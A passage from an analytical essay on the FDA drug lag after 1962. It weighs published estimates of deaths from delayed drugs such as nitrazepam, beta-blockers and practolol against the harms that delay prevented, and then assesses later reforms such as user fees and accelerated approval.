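In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), Wardell also blamed individual reviewers. In 1969 the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether aspirin prevents repeat heart attacks. According to Wardell, an FDA reviewer demanded more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin, and Squibb eventually gave up. Five years later the National Institutes of Health began a publicly funded $16 million trial of the same question.

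Later events fit the accounts given by Seidman's informants and Wardell, though the informants were anonymous colleagues of the man they criticised and Wardell was campaigning for reform. From 1970 the FDA's managers began to clear the bottleneck, partly by moving medical officers to other jobs, and approvals of heart drugs resumed. A government investigation later found that the managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline officers who treated drug companies as adversaries. It did not find that the companies were responsible for this, and it did not assess whether patients were better off.

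If one official could stop a whole class of drugs, the lag had a cause besides the statute. The statute did strengthen his position, because after 1962 he could stop a drug simply by not approving it. But his decisions can't explain most of Wardell's table. Even without the heart drugs, 67 drugs were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States.

Differences between types of drug suggest that the proof requirement was another cause. Grabowski and colleagues note that it is presumably much easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does. An infection usually clears up within days or weeks, while it can take years to show that lowering blood pressure prevents a stroke. If the proof requirement was causing the delays, they should have been longest where proof was slowest, and in 1977–87 the lag for heart drugs was four times the lag for drugs against infections.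 Respiratory drugs don't fit so well. They had the longest lag of all, even though many asthma drugs open the airways within minutes, which is easy to measure.

### The FDA's denial

At the 1973 hearings, Senator Nelson asked Henry Simmons, the director of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, whether he knew of any significant drug that was available in another country but not in the United States, and for which Americans had no viable alternative. Simmons said he did not, and added that the key phrase was "known to be safe and effective". The FDA assured the senators that American doctors could treat any condition that responds to drugs as well as doctors anywhere in the world.

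As Seidman points out, this phrase made the denial almost a tautology. Suppose that in 1970 British doctors have been prescribing Tarvolin for three years and the FDA is still reviewing it. If the FDA considers the evidence good enough, it approves Tarvolin and the lag ends. If it doesn't, Tarvolin is not "known to be safe and effective", so its absence doesn't count as a lag. The FDA can therefore deny that there is a lag whether Tarvolin saves thousands of lives or none. The only exception is a drug whose foreign evidence satisfies the FDA but whose manufacturer has never applied to sell it in the United States, and Seidman thought such cases were rare. The useful question was whether the FDA was demanding too much evidence, and using the FDA's own standard to decide which drugs count can't answer it.

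The term "viable alternative" caused a similar problem. Practolol and oxprenolol, the two heart drugs that Peltzman had mentioned to Nelson, were beta-blockers, and Americans already had another beta-blocker, propranolol. But propranolol was unsafe for patients with asthma or heart failure, some of whom could take the other two.

In September 1974 Richard Crout, who by then directed the Bureau of Drugs, appeared with Wardell before two Senate subcommittees. When Senator Edward Kennedy reminded him of the earlier testimony, Crout said that "we would modify that statement today". He conceded that some of the drugs available only abroad offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety and convenience. He also called any lag in important drugs "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws on safety and effectiveness", though he did not want Congress to repeal those laws. Wardell told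 the senators that the FDA had improved markedly in the past two and a half years.

Crout's admission is good evidence that the lag existed, because the FDA had no reason to invent one. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because FDA officials were themselves suspected of causing the delays, which gave the agency a reason to blame the law.

### Britain as a control

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate the effect of the 1962 amendments from that of a general slowdown in discovery, because Britain resembled the United States but had not passed such a law. The United States had required safety reviews before marketing since 1938, and the amendments added a requirement to prove efficacy. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until its Medicines Act took effect in 1971. If scientists were running out of easy discoveries, or if better toxicology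 was making research more expensive, British companies should have suffered too. They should also have felt the shock of thalidomide, which had been on sale in Britain but not in the United States.

They measured research productivity as N/E. N is the number of new chemical entities that a country's laboratories discovered and that went on sale there in a given year. E is average spending on drug research four to six years earlier, in 1963 dollars. They left out imported drugs because American companies sold many of their discoveries in Britain, and a slump in American research would otherwise have reduced the British figures as well. The table shows drugs per $100 million of research spending.

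| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, drug research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen threefold anyway, as Britain's did, then something specific to the United States doubled the cost of a new drug.

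A regression gave a similar answer. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that without the amendments American productivity would have declined after 1960 at the British rate, about 15 percent a year. They estimated that from 1962 onward it was lower than this by 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, which means each new drug cost about 2.3 times (e^0.85) as much as it otherwise would have. In other versions they replaced the single drop in 1962 with the FDA's average approval time, which rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967, or allowed for research taking longer to produce a drug. The estimates ranged from 1.8 to 2.3. By these estimates, the law accounted for a little over a third of the total rise in cost.

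Grabowski and colleagues meant these figures to be conservative. They counted none of the British decline as an effect of regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to satisfy the FDA.

The figures could also be too high. The British data include only two years before 1962, so a couple of unusually good or bad years could change the comparison a lot. The regression counts all of 1962 as a year under the new law, although the amendments date from October.

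The last row of the table is harder to interpret. From 1966–70 to 1970–74, productivity fell by more than half in Britain but only by about a quarter in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's new law caused this. If so, it supports their case, because productivity dropped when Britain began to require proof of efficacy. But over the whole period from 1960–61 to 1970–74, the declines were similar: productivity fell eightfold in the United States and nearly sevenfold in Britain. A slowdown that affected both countries, but reached the United States first, would also produce this pattern. The speed of the American fall counts against this explanation, since most of it came in the first few years after 1961, whereas the British decline was gradual.

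### Explanations for the lag

Research productivity is better evidence about drug loss than about drug lag. A law that doubles the cost of developing a new drug will leave some drugs undeveloped, but it won't necessarily delay the others. An explanation of the lag has to show why drugs that already existed were on sale in Britain but not in the United States.

This rules out one of the FDA's favourite explanations for the lag, that scientists were running out of easy discoveries. A shortage of discoveries can't explain why Americans lacked a drug that somebody had already discovered. There may well have been a shortage, though, and the threefold fall in British productivity suggests something of the kind. Wardell called the idea preposterous, which seems too strong.

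More careful science is also a weak explanation for the American delay, because toxicologists everywhere could read the same journals. Officials in different countries responded differently to the toxicologists' results. When some of the newer beta-blockers were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mouse, most American trials of these drugs stopped for a time, while doctors in other countries kept prescribing them.

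Companies also decide where to apply first, and they may prefer countries where prices are high or where they already have a sales force. Before 1962, American companies generally launched their discoveries at home and then abroad. Grabowski and colleagues report that afterwards a growing share went on sale in Britain first, or only there. One of Wardell's examples is cephalexin, an antibiotic that an American company developed but that went on sale in 38 other countries before the United States. Price differences can't explain this, because American companies were free to set their own prices at home. The more likely reason is that approval was slower and more expensive in the United States. If British reviews stayed short, the increase in the FDA's average approval time from 7 months to 27 would alone account for much of a lag of one or two years.

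But the FDA's own practices, as well as the text of the statute, slowed it down. The agency was reluctant to accept foreign trials, for example, so a company with good British evidence often had to repeat the work on American patients. Britain also required proof of efficacy from 1971, yet the lag lasted at least until 1987. The two countries had similar requirements on paper but applied them very differently. The British committee that reviewed new drugs had decided to go on weighing efficacy in relation to safety, and not to use the new law to keep harmless products from the public.

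Wardell and Lasagna reasoned that if strict regulation caused the lag, the lag should shrink as the FDA became more flexible and Britain more cautious in the early 1970s. It did shrink somewhat. By mid-1974 the gap in antibacterial drugs had almost gone, and the gap in respiratory drugs was much smaller. However, American clinical studies were also improving and foreign companies were getting better at selling in the United States, and Wardell later wrote that it was difficult to tell how much each change had contributed.

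### How the lag closed

In *Do International Launch Strategies of Pharmaceutical Corporations Respond to Changes in the Regulatory Environment?*, Varol, Costa-Font and McGuire (2010) followed 845 drugs launched in both the United States and Britain between 1960 and 2008. They measured the time between each drug's first launch anywhere in the world and its launch in each of the two countries.

For drugs that first appeared in 1960–84, the median delay was about three years in Britain and Germany, and three and a half to four in Italy, France and Spain. The paper gives conflicting figures for the United States, half a year longer than the slowest of these countries in one passage and about eight years in another. For drugs from 1984–95, the American delay was about three years, and the United States had joined Britain and Germany among the fastest countries. Most drugs from 1995–2008 launched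 first in the United States. Germany and Britain followed within a year, France and Italy after about two years, and Spain about a year after that. Japan was the slowest of the seven large markets in all three periods.

The delays for the most recent drugs look shorter than they were. A drug that first appeared in 2005 could be in the sample only if it had reached both the United States and Britain by 2008, so slower drugs are missing. Their absence has less effect on which country appears to have received drugs first. The sample also excludes drugs that reached only one of the two countries.

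Varol and colleagues give much of the credit to the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which extended patents to make up for some of the time lost in testing and review. That would have made the American market more attractive, but the 1977–87 comparison showed no narrowing by 1987, so any effect must have come later. Their periods are also too long to separate the Act's effects from those of other changes, such as the fees companies began paying in 1992 to fund faster FDA reviews.

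Their European results show that a lag can exist without any difference in proof rules. Since 1995 companies have been able to get a single approval valid throughout the European Union. Drugs approved this way still reached some member countries later than others, mainly because governments set prices differently and companies did not want a low price in Spain to lower what they could charge in Germany. In Japan, by contrast, proof rules were a major cause of the lag. Japan used to require companies to repeat all their clinical trials on Japanese patients. In 1998 it began to accept foreign trials if one additional study showed that the drug behaved similarly in Japanese people, and by 2003 a quarter of its new approvals used this route.

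Crout had told the Senate that any American lag in important drugs resulted inevitably from the law's standards. By the end of the century, most new drugs went on sale first in the United States, even though the law still required substantial evidence that they worked.

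## How many patients were harmed by the delay, and how many were spared?

Some Americans probably died because they couldn't get drugs that British doctors already had. The delay also spared others from injuries that new drugs caused in Britain. FDA critics' estimates of deaths from the delay range from a few thousand for one sleeping drug to 120,000 a decade for all drugs.

### How to calculate a death toll

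The usual method multiplies the deaths a drug would prevent each year if every suitable patient took it by the years of delay and by the share of those patients who would have received it. Suppose Tarvolin, the invented heart drug, could prevent 2,000 American deaths a year but arrives five years late, and 40 percent of suitable patients would have taken it. The delay then causes 2,000 × 5 × 0.4 = 4,000 deaths.

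| Change | Deaths prevented per year | Years of delay | Share treated | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 5 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Half the benefit | 1,000 | 5 | 40% | 2,000 |
| Half the delay | 2,000 | 2.5 | 40% | 2,000 |
| Half the share | 2,000 | 5 | 20% | 2,000 |
| All three halved | 1,000 | 2.5 | 20% | 500 |

Someone who is too optimistic by a factor of two about everything therefore ends up with eight times the true toll.

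Each input is easy to overstate. The benefit depends on what patients took instead. If an older drug already on sale could prevent 1,500 of the 2,000 deaths, Tarvolin would prevent only 500 more a year, and the toll would fall to 1,000. The share treated depends on doctors, who may take years to adopt a new drug. The best guide to that share is how many patients abroad were taking the drug. The length of the delay depends on when anyone knew the drug worked. If British doctors had Tarvolin from 1967 but learned only in 1970 that it prevented deaths, few would have prescribed it for that purpose before then. Only the last two years of the American delay would count, and the toll would be 1,600.

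### Nitrazepam

Nitrazepam, a sleeping drug from the same family as Valium, went on sale in Britain in 1965. Its great advantage over barbiturates, the older sleeping drugs, which killed many people, was that patients usually survived an overdose. Doctors at one poisoning centre treated 102 people who had overdosed on nitrazepam, and none became deeply unconscious. The FDA approved no sleeping drug from nitrazepam's family until flurazepam in 1971.

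Official figures for 1966 and 1969 recorded a combined 1,514 fatal accidental poisonings with sedatives and sleeping drugs. That is 757 a year, or about 3,785 in five years, which Wardell and Lasagna gave as at least 3,700. This total includes deaths that the sleeping drug nitrazepam would not have prevented. Because nitrazepam made up a third of all sleeping-drug use in New Zealand by 1971, they concluded that it could have prevented a third of the deaths, or about 1,250.

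The larger number is the one that spread. Henninger, who wrote most of the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorials on drug regulation in the 1980s, wrote in *Drug Lag* that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because the FDA did not clear nitrazepam until 1971. He took the figure from Peltzman's account of Wardell's work. The date is also wrong, because 1971 is the date for flurazepam. In 1979 Wardell was still complaining that Americans could not get nitrazepam.

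Even 1,250 may be too high, because New Zealand's poisons centre had written to every doctor there recommending drugs of this type, and nitrazepam's share there had presumably taken some years to reach a third. If American use had climbed steadily from nothing to a third over the five years, it would have averaged a sixth, and nitrazepam would have prevented about 630 deaths. But Wardell and Lasagna considered the official count of deaths a gross underestimate, and it did not include suicides. Doubling that count would raise the estimate back to about 1,250.

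Doctors abroad used the drug, but its advantage in overdoses took time to establish. A report on 27 patients appeared in 1969 and the larger one in 1972, after the five years were over. American doctors also had substitutes. Valium and Librium were already on sale, and doctors could legally prescribe them for sleep, although the FDA had not approved that use.

Nitrazepam's manufacturer, Roche, had never applied to sell it as a sleeping drug in the United States, so the FDA had not refused it. Wardell and Lasagna made extensive enquiries but could not determine how much the cost of approval had deterred the company and how much other reasons had. If the rules kept nitrazepam out, they did so by discouraging an application, which makes it a case of drug loss.

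### Beta-blockers and second heart attacks

The largest claims about any one class of drugs concern beta-blockers used to prevent second heart attacks. In November 1981 the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol for this purpose, seven months after publication of a trial showing that it worked. The agency itself estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer applied this rate to the seven-month delay and got roughly 4,000 to 5,800 preventable deaths. He added that Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence for beta-blockers as early as 1974. If the delay began then, it lasted seven years and led to 45,000 to 70,000 preventable deaths.

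The yearly benefit is the strongest part of this estimate, because the FDA had no motive to exaggerate it. The seven-year delay is more doubtful. An agency that approved every heart treatment on the first encouraging evidence would also approve some that didn't work. Clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol, reached Britain four years before the United States. Wardell and Lasagna called this a medical advantage for Britain, provided that clofibrate prevented disease. But they noted that a large American trial had just failed to show a benefit in people who had already had a heart attack.

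The share of patients who would have been treated is also doubtful. Gieringer's calculation assumes that doctors would have achieved the full benefit in the FDA's estimate from the first day, but his own figures on high blood pressure suggest otherwise. Effective drugs had been available since the 1950s, yet surveys in 1960–62 found that only 11.9 percent of Americans with the condition had it under control. Control reached 45 percent only after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. If the FDA's estimate assumed that every suitable patient would take timolol, but on average only a quarter would have, the seven-year toll falls to between 11,000 and 17,500. Gieringer gives no figure for how many British heart attack survivors were taking beta-blockers in those years. Wardell and Lasagna's 1972 survey of British specialists found that the drugs were widely used, but for angina and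 high blood pressure rather than for treating heart attack survivors.

Americans also had a substitute, propranolol, which had been on sale since 1968. Gieringer concedes in a footnote that doctors could have prescribed it to heart attack survivors, but he argues that doctors are reluctant to use a drug for an unapproved and unproven purpose. That is probably true, but British doctors had no proof before the trials either.

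Later accounts gave a longer delay. *Deadly Overcaution*, a 1990 attack on the FDA by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a ten-year delay, from 1967 to 1976, in approving beta-blockers to reduce heart attacks. Henninger gives the same dates and a benefit of at least 10,000 lives a year. Multiplying the two gives 90,000 deaths or more, but for most of that period nobody had shown that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks, and Americans could get propranolol for all but the first year or so.

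Donald Kennedy, an FDA commissioner, defended the delay by arguing that some beta-blockers might cause tumours and that patients would take them for many years. The suspicion had some basis, since pronethalol, the first beta-blocker doctors used, had caused cancer in mice. Wardell answered that the FDA was taking credit for protecting Americans from the only drugs yet shown to reduce deaths after a heart attack. By the late 1970s his argument was stronger, because patients abroad had been taking the newer beta-blockers for years and could have provided more relevant evidence than mice.

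### Gieringer's totals

Gieringer also wanted a figure for all drugs. He took eleven causes of death that drugs had helped to reduce, measured how far the death rate from each fell between 1950 and 1977, and asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of each fall was due to drugs. From their answers, he estimated that drugs accounted for 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by 1977.

Spread over 27 years, that is an improvement of 1.9 to 3.8 deaths per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's death rate would have been that much higher. In a country of 200 million people, this means 3,700 to 7,600 more deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, for which the first effective drugs came before 1950, lowers the bottom of the ten-year range to 32,000. Gieringer scaled this range to the FDA's average approval time for important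 drugs, which different reports put at 8 to 19 months, and got 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade.

To estimate how much harm the delay prevented, he listed every drug accident from 1950 to 1980 that killed or disabled at least 100 people worldwide. These accidents killed about 1,000 Americans and disabled another 1,000. He calculated that at the rate of other developed countries, the United States would have had a further 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries. He credited American regulation with preventing 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. On these figures, the delay did between 2 and 24 times as much harm as it prevented.

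Blood pressure drugs accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in deaths, by reducing deaths from hypertension and stroke. Gieringer acknowledges that most of the gains in his table came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA was quick. His total therefore estimates how many deaths a delay would cause if later drugs were as valuable as those of the 1950s, rather than counting deaths from actual delays. He also admits that doctors neglected the blood pressure drugs for many years after they became available, so approving them later might have caused fewer deaths than his formula implies.

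The choice of baseline matters even more. Gieringer counted the FDA's entire review as delay, but the 1938 Act also required a review, which took seven months on average before 1962. Counting only the extra time reduces the delay in his calculation from 8–19 months to 1–12, and the estimated deaths to roughly 3,000 to 76,000 a decade. The bottom of that range is below the 5,000 casualties prevented. By 1967, however, the average review took 30 months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. By the same method, those 23 extra months would mean 61,000 to 146,000 deaths a decade, not counting the effect of longer testing before an application.

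The estimate of benefits leaves out small accidents and anyone who got worse on a useless drug that the law would have kept off the market, while the estimate of costs leaves out illness that doesn't kill. Wardell and Lasagna asked British specialists what would happen without co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial drug that reached Americans five years late. The specialists thought somewhat more than half of patients with kidney infections would do just as well on something else, but that 22 percent had infections the alternatives could not treat. Specialists also estimated that a fifth of the gastric ulcer patients who took carbenoxolone, which Americans lacked altogether, avoided surgery because of it.

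*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* cites Gieringer as putting the loss of life from delay "in the hundreds of thousands". His rates would give a total of about 48,000 to 276,000 deaths from 1962 to 1985, so the phrase fits only the upper part of his range. His method makes it fairly likely that delay did more harm than good in the late 1960s, when it was longest. The balance was much less certain by the mid-1980s, when reviews were quicker.

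### What British patients suffered

Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, found that new drugs had injured more people in Britain than in the United States, as expected given that Britain sold more of them. He still judged that Britain had gained overall, because new drugs caused only a tiny share of all drug harm and patients would have run some risks on the older drugs anyway.

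Wardell and Lasagna describe the main cases. Benziodarone, a drug for angina, came off the British market after doctors reported eleven cases of jaundice. Ibufenac, an arthritis drug, also damaged the liver, and its maker withdrew it. That damage was reversible, while an older alternative occasionally destroyed patients' bone marrow. Guanoxan, a drug for high blood pressure, harmed the liver too. British doctors seem to have reserved it for patients whom nothing else helped, since sales figures suggest less than one day of guanoxan treatment for every 400 days on a leading competitor.

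The FDA gave Senator Nelson's subcommittee its own list of 26 drugs that were sold in other countries although American testing had been limited or stopped for safety reasons. Wardell and Lasagna identified fourteen of them, nine of which had reached Britain in the years they studied. Some of the listed drugs, including guanoxan and ibufenac, really were dangerous. For others, the evidence of harm came only from animals. Verapamil, a heart drug, was listed because it had caused cataracts in dogs.

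Reports of deaths also suggested that new drugs were a small part of the problem. British investigators followed up 100 randomly chosen reports of bad reactions and concluded that drugs had probably caused fourteen deaths. All fourteen involved drugs that had been on sale in Britain for at least ten years and were also available in the United States. New Zealand, which adopted new drugs about as readily as Britain, recorded 93 deaths in four years. Only about six of those patients (6.5 percent) had taken a new drug without also taking an older one that could explain the death.

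This evidence has a serious weakness, because doctors report a reaction only once they suspect the drug caused it. In the 1960s asthma deaths rose sharply in Britain, especially among the young, and the warnings came late. The probable cause was overuse of inhalers, and much of the suspicion fell on a concentrated form of isoproterenol, an old drug. Gieringer puts the deaths in Britain and elsewhere at 3,500 and estimates that a similar disaster in the United States would have killed 8,000.

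Wardell and Lasagna did not count these deaths against Britain's openness to new drugs. They pointed out that isoproterenol was not new and that no company had applied to sell the concentrated form in the United States. But Roche had not applied to sell nitrazepam there either. Anyone who blames the American rules for the absence of nitrazepam should also credit them for the absence of the concentrated inhaler, and on these figures the credit would be larger. Leaving both out is more consistent, unless someone can show why the companies did not apply. Gieringer doubted that the FDA would have spotted the danger if a company had applied, because the deaths came from excessive use, which doctors don't see in a trial.

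The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes the comparison of drugs introduced in 1977–87, which found only a small difference between the two countries in the number withdrawn for safety reasons. That supports Wardell's view, though a drug that injured ten people counts the same in this comparison as one that injured a thousand.

### Practolol

In March 1973, Senator Nelson demanded that Peltzman name a good drug that Americans lacked, and practolol was one of his two answers. It was a reasonable answer at the time. British doctors had been prescribing practolol since 1970, trials had shown that it relieved angina, and it suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take propranolol.

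Doctors then discovered that practolol could damage the skin, dry and scar the eyes, and affect the tissue at the back of the abdomen. Gieringer records about 1,000 claims of injury, 100 of them severe, and notes that the side effects were discovered only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain (one patient taking a drug for one year is one patient-year). If the severe cases came from about that much use, they occurred once in every 2,500 patient-years. A trial that gave practolol to 1,000 people for a year would have had only a one-in-three chance of including a severe case, and someone would still have had to connect symptoms such as dry eyes with a heart drug.

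The FDA did not protect Americans from practolol by foreseeing these injuries. It was concerned about tumours in mice, and the manufacturer never submitted the drug for approval. American researchers were still giving it to patients in trials when the harms became known.

Wardell knew all this when he wrote in 1979 that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally after heart attacks. He thought the side effects would be small and controllable, and acceptable to patients at such high risk of death. His estimate is open to the same doubts as the one for timolol, since "optimally" assumes that doctors choose the right patients and treat all of them. But his reasoning about risk is sound. A person with a substantial chance of dying within a year may sensibly accept a small chance of eye damage, at least until a safer beta-blocker is shown to work equally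 well, while a person with angina who does well on propranolol has no reason to accept it.

The verdict on practolol changed at least twice. In 1973 the drug's absence looked like a false rejection, but by 1975 it looked fortunate. In 1979 Wardell could argue that it was a false rejection after all, but for different patients and because of a benefit that Peltzman had not mentioned. A list of false rejections therefore needs to include which patients each drug would have helped, what else they could have taken, and when the evidence came in.

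Any early list of delayed drugs is also likely to include some that later turn out badly, because critics choose drugs that look good on the evidence so far. Relief from angina shows up within weeks, while a rare injury may take years to appear. Wardell and Lasagna doubted that the United States had gained anything by waiting nine years longer than Britain for fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant. In 1997 its makers withdrew it after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves. But an early list will also miss benefits not yet discovered, such as the prevention of second heart attacks by beta-blockers. The fairest test would be to list all the delayed drugs at one date, including those critics never mentioned, and follow each for ten or twenty years.

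### Drugs that nobody developed

Researchers who followed the drugs on a list would still learn nothing about drug loss. Wardell and Lasagna wrote in 1975 that no one knew whether the United States had suppressed innovation outright, and Gieringer left suppressed drugs out of his totals. Peltzman's figure of 200 is still the main estimate of how many drugs were suppressed, and it is probably too high.

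Wardell later looked for drug loss at an earlier stage by counting the new compounds that American companies tested in people for the first time. The count had generally declined since 1964, and it may have fallen by as much as 40 percent between 1974 and 1976. About one in ten of these compounds eventually won approval, so every ten that companies abandoned would mean about one lost medicine, if the abandoned compounds were as good as the rest. They may not have been, because a company that cuts back will probably drop its least promising compounds, which would make the loss smaller. But it will also drop compounds with too few potential buyers, and some of those might have worked very well.

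The number of lives lost is even harder to estimate than the number of drugs lost. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, which excerpts a recent article by Charles Hooper and David Henderson, blames the 1962 law for six decades of lost lives because companies developed fewer good drugs. Some people probably did die for this reason. But a few drugs save most of the lives. Peltzman estimated that a two-year delay in the first three effective drugs for tuberculosis would have cost 13,000 lives. Many other useful drugs, such as those for hay fever, prevent hardly any deaths. If none of the 200 missing drugs was as important as those for tuberculosis, few people might have died, but the absence of even one such drug could have killed more people than the lack of nitrazepam.

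The evidence establishes that Americans waited years for treatments that helped people. These included co-trimoxazole, propranolol for angina, and deferoxamine, the only specific antidote to iron poisoning, which reached the United States six years after Britain. The range of drugs that British specialists relied on suggests that many beneficial treatments were delayed or lost. But these estimates can't give an upper limit on how many, or the percentage of good drugs that the rules stopped. Calculating that percentage would require knowing how many good drugs there would have been without the rules, including the ones that no company ever made.

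## What happened when the proof requirements were relaxed?

Since 1992 Congress and the FDA have loosened the rules for new drugs several times. Each change is a partial test of the critics' claim that strict proof requirements delayed useful drugs or kept them from patients altogether, and of the defenders' claim that the requirements kept out useless and harmful drugs.

The effect depends on which rule changed. Suppose the company behind Tarvolin, the invented heart drug, has finished its trials. If the FDA reviews them in twelve months instead of thirty, patients get the drug eighteen months sooner on the same evidence. If the FDA approves it because it lowers blood pressure, before anyone knows whether it prevents heart attacks, patients also get it sooner, but their doctors know less about it. Faster review should shorten the drug lag without letting in more bad drugs, unless reviewers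 rush and miss something. Accepting weaker evidence will let in more drugs that don't work, along with more that do.

### User fees and faster review

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies that applied for approval, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers. In return, it agreed to review deadlines, at first twelve months for most applications and six for priority drugs. By the end of the decade, the typical approval time had fallen from about two years to about one. Companies still had to supply substantial evidence that their drugs worked.

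Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the earlier sales were worth $14–31 billion to patients and companies together, or 140,000 to 310,000 years of life at $100,000 a year. They estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, patients lost no more than 56,000 years of life to these drugs, so the benefit was at least two and a half times the harm.

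Philipson and colleagues inferred the benefit of faster review from what buyers paid, much as Peltzman had, and then converted dollars into years of life. They did not count people who survived, and part of the total is company profit. Their estimate of the harm left out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. Faster review probably did more good than harm, but the ratio is very rough.

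The deadlines may have caused safety problems. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Those drugs were several times as likely as drugs approved at other times to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, and they were also more likely to receive serious warnings. FDA staff disputed the data. Difficult drugs are also more likely to take up all the available review time, so some of the difference may be due to the drugs rather than rushed reviews. Olson (2008) found in *The Risk We Bear* that drugs with shorter reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions after they went on sale. That comparison has a similar problem, because the FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for very sick patients.

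Both findings support the conclusion that the fees probably led the FDA to approve a few more unsafe drugs. But extra staff and fixed deadlines are separate policies. If reviewers made mistakes because a deadline was approaching, the FDA could have kept the extra staff and allowed more time for hard cases.

### Generic drugs and the 2020 vaccines

Mulligan returned to Peltzman's question using two later changes. One made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have run out. After Congress renewed the fees for generic applications in 2017 and the barriers to entry fell, significantly more manufacturers entered the market and consumer prices dropped. Cheap copies also reduce the reward for inventing new drugs, but Mulligan estimated that this loss was smaller than the gain to consumers, especially after 2016.

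This supports the smallest item in Peltzman's account, the $50 million a year that he thought buyers lost because older drugs faced too little competition. But it hardly tests the efficacy requirement. A generic's maker shows that its version delivers the same drug, and doesn't repeat the original trials because someone else has already proved that the drug works.

The other change was the rapid authorization of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Mulligan found that its net benefits were unprecedented because the vaccines changed the course of the whole economy as well as improving health. He also argued that a full account of the FDA's costs must include the substitutes people turn to before an approved product exists, some of which are unsafe, ineffective and outside the agency's control.

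But vaccines in a pandemic are an unusual case. The virus was so common that trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could count enough infections within months, while a company testing a heart failure drug may have to wait years for enough deaths. Governments also paid for doses before the trials had results, so manufacturing did not have to wait. And few drugs have benefits on the scale of these vaccines, since a month's delay harmed almost everyone, including people who had lost their jobs but would never have caught the disease.

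The evidence of efficacy was also good, because the vaccines went through large randomized trials. The FDA mainly gave up longer follow-up. The episode is a good argument for working fast and starting production early, but a much weaker one for approving drugs on less evidence.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA began to accept weaker proof in 1992, through a program called accelerated approval. It covers serious diseases for which patients lack good treatments. A company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as a blood test or tumour size, if the effect is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial doesn't show the benefit.

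According to the FDA, the legal standard is unchanged, and these drugs still need substantial evidence. That is correct for the surrogate, since a trial can show convincingly that a drug shrinks tumours. But the inference from smaller tumours to longer or better lives is doubtful, because surrogates in cancer are only weakly to moderately related to survival or quality of life.

Sometimes an early measure does predict survival. In 2001 the FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukemia because it restored patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary point out that deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that the drop shows in national cancer statistics, and that Swedish patients regained a nearly normal life expectancy. More patients would have died if the FDA had waited several years for survival data.

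Imatinib is an often-cited example, so it's a poor guide to other drugs approved early. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) examined 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 through 2020 and looked for survival results up to November 2024. They also estimated how many people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over, took each drug before the FDA confirmed or withdrew its approval.

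| Effect on survival | Approved uses | Medicare patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 27 (30%) | 80,885 (45%) |
| No survival benefit found | 30 (33%) | 86,085 (48%) |
| Unknown | 33 (37%) | 11,738 (7%) |

Of the 57 uses with a known result, 27 (47 percent) extended life. The success rate would be 30 percent if all the unknown uses failed and 67 percent if they all succeeded. The true rate is probably closer to 30 percent than to 67 percent, because a company with a good survival result has a strong reason to publish it. But for some of the unknown uses, the trials had not yet run long enough to give a result.

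The FDA's own assessments are more favorable. By November 2024 it had converted 51 of the 90 approvals to regular ones, companies had withdrawn 16, and 23 were still waiting. Only 25 of the 51 conversions had evidence of longer survival. For the other 26, the FDA accepted a second surrogate result as confirmation of the first, so "confirmed" means less than a patient might suppose.

A drug that doesn't lengthen life can still be worth taking if it improves the time that remains, but few companies measured quality of life, so the evidence is thin. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Of these trials, 34 showed longer survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. European cancer specialists also grade treatments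 on a scale that credits benefits other than survival. Of the 98 trials that could be graded, 46 showed a high clinical benefit and 23 a low one. Survival alone therefore understates how many of these drugs helped, though perhaps not by much, since companies may well have been more likely to report quality of life when the results were good.

### Were the early approvals worth it?

One very good drug can outweigh several useless ones, so Naci and colleagues estimated how much longer patients lived because they got the drugs early. They combined the survival results from the trials with the number of Medicare patients who started each drug, and compared these patients with patients on the older treatment. Early access added about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022. That is an average of about five months for each of the 178,708 patients, including those who took drugs that did nothing.

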